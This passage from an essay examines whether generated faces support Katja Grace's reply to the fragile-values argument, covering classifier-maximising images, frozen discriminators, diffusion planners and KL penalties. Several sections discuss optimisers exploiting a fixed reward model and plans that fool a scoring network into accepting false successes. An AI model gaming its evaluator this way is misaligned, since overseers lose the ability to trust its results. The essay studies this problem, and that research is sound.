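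The flow also has to be kept out of the optimisation. If researchers add its likelihood to the score, or use it to choose the optimiser's settings, the samples may come to pass the test without becoming more natural. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to detect an attacker whose images were both on the manifold and typical in latent space.

After the main measurements, a separate run can exploit this weakness on purpose by having the optimiser raise the classifier's score while keeping the flow's measurements within the range of held-out photographs. If this easily produced unrecognisable images that passed, a normal result in the other arms would be weak evidence that their samples were natural. A normal result would be more convincing if a serious search found no such images, although a better optimiser might still find some.

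## What does this say about the argument from the most face-like image?

Generated faces have been used as evidence in a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI systems would probably cause an existential catastrophe. Part of that argument is the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a description of them with one component missing could lead to a world people would hate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the claim, gave the example of an AI whose goals leave out boredom. It might replay one experience that people value forever.

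Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. She pointed to This Person Does Not Exist, a website of GAN-generated faces. If machine learning can capture something as intricate as a face without dropping an essential part, it might do the same for human values.

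In October 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When someone asked what he meant, he granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but objected that the most face-like image it could find would not look much like a human face.

Both sides of the argument could be right, because a generator can produce realistic faces even if the image that maximises some network's face score is a meaningless pattern. Experiments on generators and fixed classifiers largely support this. The people who joined the argument mostly disagreed about which of the two facts matters for advanced AI.

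### Which image is the most face-like?

Soares did not specify how to score how face-like an image is. One commenter thought the most natural reading of "most face-like" was the image at the point of highest density in a generator's latent space, where every Gaussian latent variable is zero. With StyleGAN2-ADA, this gave an ordinary human face.

That result shows that the centre of this generator's latent space is harmless, but the central latent doesn't necessarily give the image with the highest probability density. The densest images that Karczewski and colleagues found under diffusion models did not look like ordinary photographs. More importantly, setting the latents to zero doesn't optimise any score for looking like a face.

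The same commenter guessed that Soares meant the image that maximises the output of a classifier or discriminator, and asked why this should matter when nobody uses face generators that way. Another participant answered with an analogy to essays. Getting a really good essay requires a measure of quality that stays reliable while a writer optimises against it, and being able to produce typical essays doesn't provide one. Picking the most probable essay doesn't help either, since that would be a single word. One written defence of Soares's side was that the method's failure is the point, since people avoid it because they know it gives unrealistic images.

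However, a discriminator's score is an odd measure of how face-like an image is. A face GAN's discriminator is trained only on photographs of faces and the generator's imitations of them, so its training doesn't specifically teach it to score a face above a teapot. Even the optimal discriminator measures a density ratio, which can keep rising far from every real face. A classifier with a "face" label is closer to what Soares described, but it too is trained only to separate faces from the other things in its training set. A strange maximum therefore shows that the score is unsafe to maximise, but not that the generator, or even the classifier, has failed to learn what ordinary faces look like.

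People might fail the same test. One participant expected that an image optimised to excite a particular person's face-detecting brain circuits would also look disturbing, and another wondered whether cartoon faces already exploit those circuits. Nobody has run this exact experiment. The closest evidence is from stimuli optimised against a model of brain responses. The image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like, but that could be due to errors in the model rather than how brains respond.

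### The predictions

One commenter predicted that if developers froze a GAN's discriminator and kept training its generator, the generator would start to produce weird, nonhuman images. Farnia and Ozdaglar had published such experiments on celebrity faces two years earlier, and their results confirmed at least the loss of realism.

The commenter wanted to draw a lesson about actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one network acts and another, the critic, estimates how good its actions are. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops learning and the actor can exploit its errors. Training an image generator against a fixed reward model is a fairly close parallel.

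Ege Erdil, who discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, described the same failure in protein design. He recalled a talk in which researchers train a classifier to predict some property of a protein, fix its weights and search for the protein with the highest predicted value, but the search returns garbage. He thought this happened because a search for a protein unlike the known ones is, by design, a search where the classifier had no training data.

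The commenter who predicted the frozen-discriminator result also expected the image with the highest discriminator score to look at least as strange as those of DeepDream, an early program that exaggerated whatever a classifier detected in a picture. Maximising an ordinary classifier's score without constraints does produce such patterns. But no one seems to have published the same test on the discriminator of a fully trained face GAN, with every pixel free to change. The result would probably depend on how the discriminator was trained, since adversarial training changes the result for classifiers.

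A third prediction is that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, guiding it towards faces with a classifier would be fiddly or impossible, and the faces would come out weird and nightmarish. On this account, guidance towards faces normally works well because faces are common in the training data, so a sampler can raise the face score while still producing images that are typical for the model.

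Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose one in a trillion of the model's ordinary samples is a convincing face, to which the classifier gives a probability of 1. Suppose also that one in a million is a pattern that is not a face but still gets 0.9, and that everything else gets almost zero. Reweighting by the fifth power of the classifier's probability leaves about 590,000 false faces for every real one. Real faces become the majority only when the power exceeds 131, which is far above ordinary guidance strengths. At such strengths, practical guidance overshoots even the reweighted distribution.

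This experiment also appears to be untested, and the nearest results give some support to each side. Nguyen and colleagues' latent search and GARDO's reward training both produced kinds of picture that the training had not targeted. But those generators recombined familiar parts, whereas a model trained without faces would have to find eyes and mouths as well as their arrangement. It might learn some of this from statues or animals unless the researchers removed those from the training data too. They would also need to show that the same classifier could guide a model trained with faces, because otherwise the classifier might be the cause of a failure.

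### Planners that sample instead of maximising

The most developed defence of Grace's analogy came from a commenter who expected advanced AI to plan in the way that diffusion models draw. A diffusion planner learns to remove noise from sequences of actions and their consequences. A second network, comparable to the one that connects images with text, steers the sampling towards plans that meet a goal. The planner then samples from

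p(plan | goal),

and never searches for the single plan with the highest score. More computation spent on sampling produces more realistic plans, just as it produces more realistic faces, not the most face-like one.

On this view, Soares's example illustrates the wrong failure. The planning equivalent of a grotesque face is a plan too unrealistic to work, which is not very dangerous. The dangerous case is when the second network can't tell good plans from bad ones, which is like asking for a picture of a happy person and getting a highly realistic picture of a corpse.

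The defence holds for exact sampling. It is weaker for guidance as people use it, which does push for a higher score, as one of the commenter's opponents objected. Such guidance relies on the learned distribution to limit the damage. The commenter also claimed that more optimisation leads to worse outcomes only in fairly contrived scenarios. Flow-GRPO's results count against that, because ordinary reward training on GenEval damaged image quality. However, the KL penalty prevented most of the measured damage, which supports the commenter's broader idea that a learned distribution can restrain an optimiser.

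The commenter also argued that networks could classify images better than people long before other networks could generate realistic ones, so judging plans might likewise be easier than making them. But those early classifiers included AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues fooled with meaningless patterns. The classifiers' accuracy on photographs is evidence that networks can judge samples nobody has optimised against them.

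The commenter called the assumption of a static discriminator something of a strawman, because developers could keep retraining the discriminator as the planner improves. This is a good reply for images, since Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators kept their quality when the discriminator could keep learning.

The argument is harder to apply to plans, because a GAN's discriminator doesn't need anyone to judge the faces. The training software labels each image automatically by whether it came from a camera or the generator. If developers trained a plan discriminator in the same way, on people's plans and generated ones, the planner would learn to imitate people. To find plans better than any person's, someone or something has to label which plans are good.

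Imitation has other limits. A planner confined to what people would do won't find good plans that nobody would think of, and it will copy human mistakes. It isn't necessarily safe either, since a person might try to build a dangerous optimiser. The defender of diffusion planners replied that these planners could also learn from simulated futures and go beyond human examples. The opponent objected that any penalty for atypical plans still rules out many worthwhile ones. Image generators show this trade-off on a small scale. In GARDO's ten-object test, for example, an ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the improvement.

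### Score or distribution?

Much of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI will maximise a learned score or sample from a learned distribution. Image experiments can't settle which kind developers will build, but they suggest that the choice is a matter of degree. Text-to-image models sample from a learned distribution, but developers also guide that sampling and fine-tune the models against rewards. If the fine-tuning includes a KL penalty, its weight β sets how close the result comes to pure maximisation.

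Sampling also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Suppose that one in a thousand of a planner's plans achieves an easy goal, while one in 100,000 only appears to achieve it and fools the scoring network. If we sample only from plans that the network accepts, about 1% are false successes. If the goal is so hard that only one plan in a billion achieves it, and the rate of deceptive plans stays the same, about 99.99% of the accepted plans are false successes. The planner would produce all of these plans anyway, so a check for samples outside its distribution would not detect them.

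One of the sceptics said the requirement is that fooling the evaluator must be at least as hard as doing the task. Drawing a face comes close to meeting it, because an image that looks like a face to everyone is, for most purposes, a picture of a face. Fernandez made this point to Erdil, who agreed. People judge drawings of faces almost flawlessly, whereas in many situations where a diamond seems to be safe in its room, it has gone. Plans are even harder to judge, because the evaluator has to predict their consequences as well as decide whether they are good.

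The concession matters because Fernandez had thought the section on values was the strongest part of Grace's essay. He concluded that the argument from faces moves the difficulty from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned instead of what a person would believe. He put the chance of catastrophe from human-level AI at 60 or 70%, perhaps higher. Erdil was less worried than Grace but did not find her arguments convincing.

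Even with faces, people are good at judging only single images. Nobody looking at a few hundred generated faces would notice that the generator never produces some kinds of face, or that it fails once in a million images. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million images from This Person Does Not Exist would look very unrealistic. Such errors do almost no harm in pictures, and developers can retrain the generator on them, but a low average error rate is much less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

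Fernandez said he would be fairly happy with one mistake in a million, because he had expected most superintelligent systems to aim at something worthless. Erdil would not be happy with that rate, since many systems would each make many decisions. If errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error in a million decisions, and an error would be almost certain in ten million. An optimiser that searches for the errors would find them sooner.

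Several other commenters argued that the analogy missed the real difficulty, which is that a superintelligent AI would of course understand human values but might not care about them. Grace's defenders replied that the quality of a learned concept matters if developers want to make it the AI's goal before the AI is powerful. They cited Bill Hibbard's older proposal that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that the AI would recognise happiness more accurately than humans do and that no smiley face would fool it.

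The fooling images support Yudkowsky on one point, because they fooled classifiers that were accurate on ordinary examples. A better recogniser might resist more optimisation, though. Experiments on image scores don't bear on whether an AI that recognises happiness would care about it.
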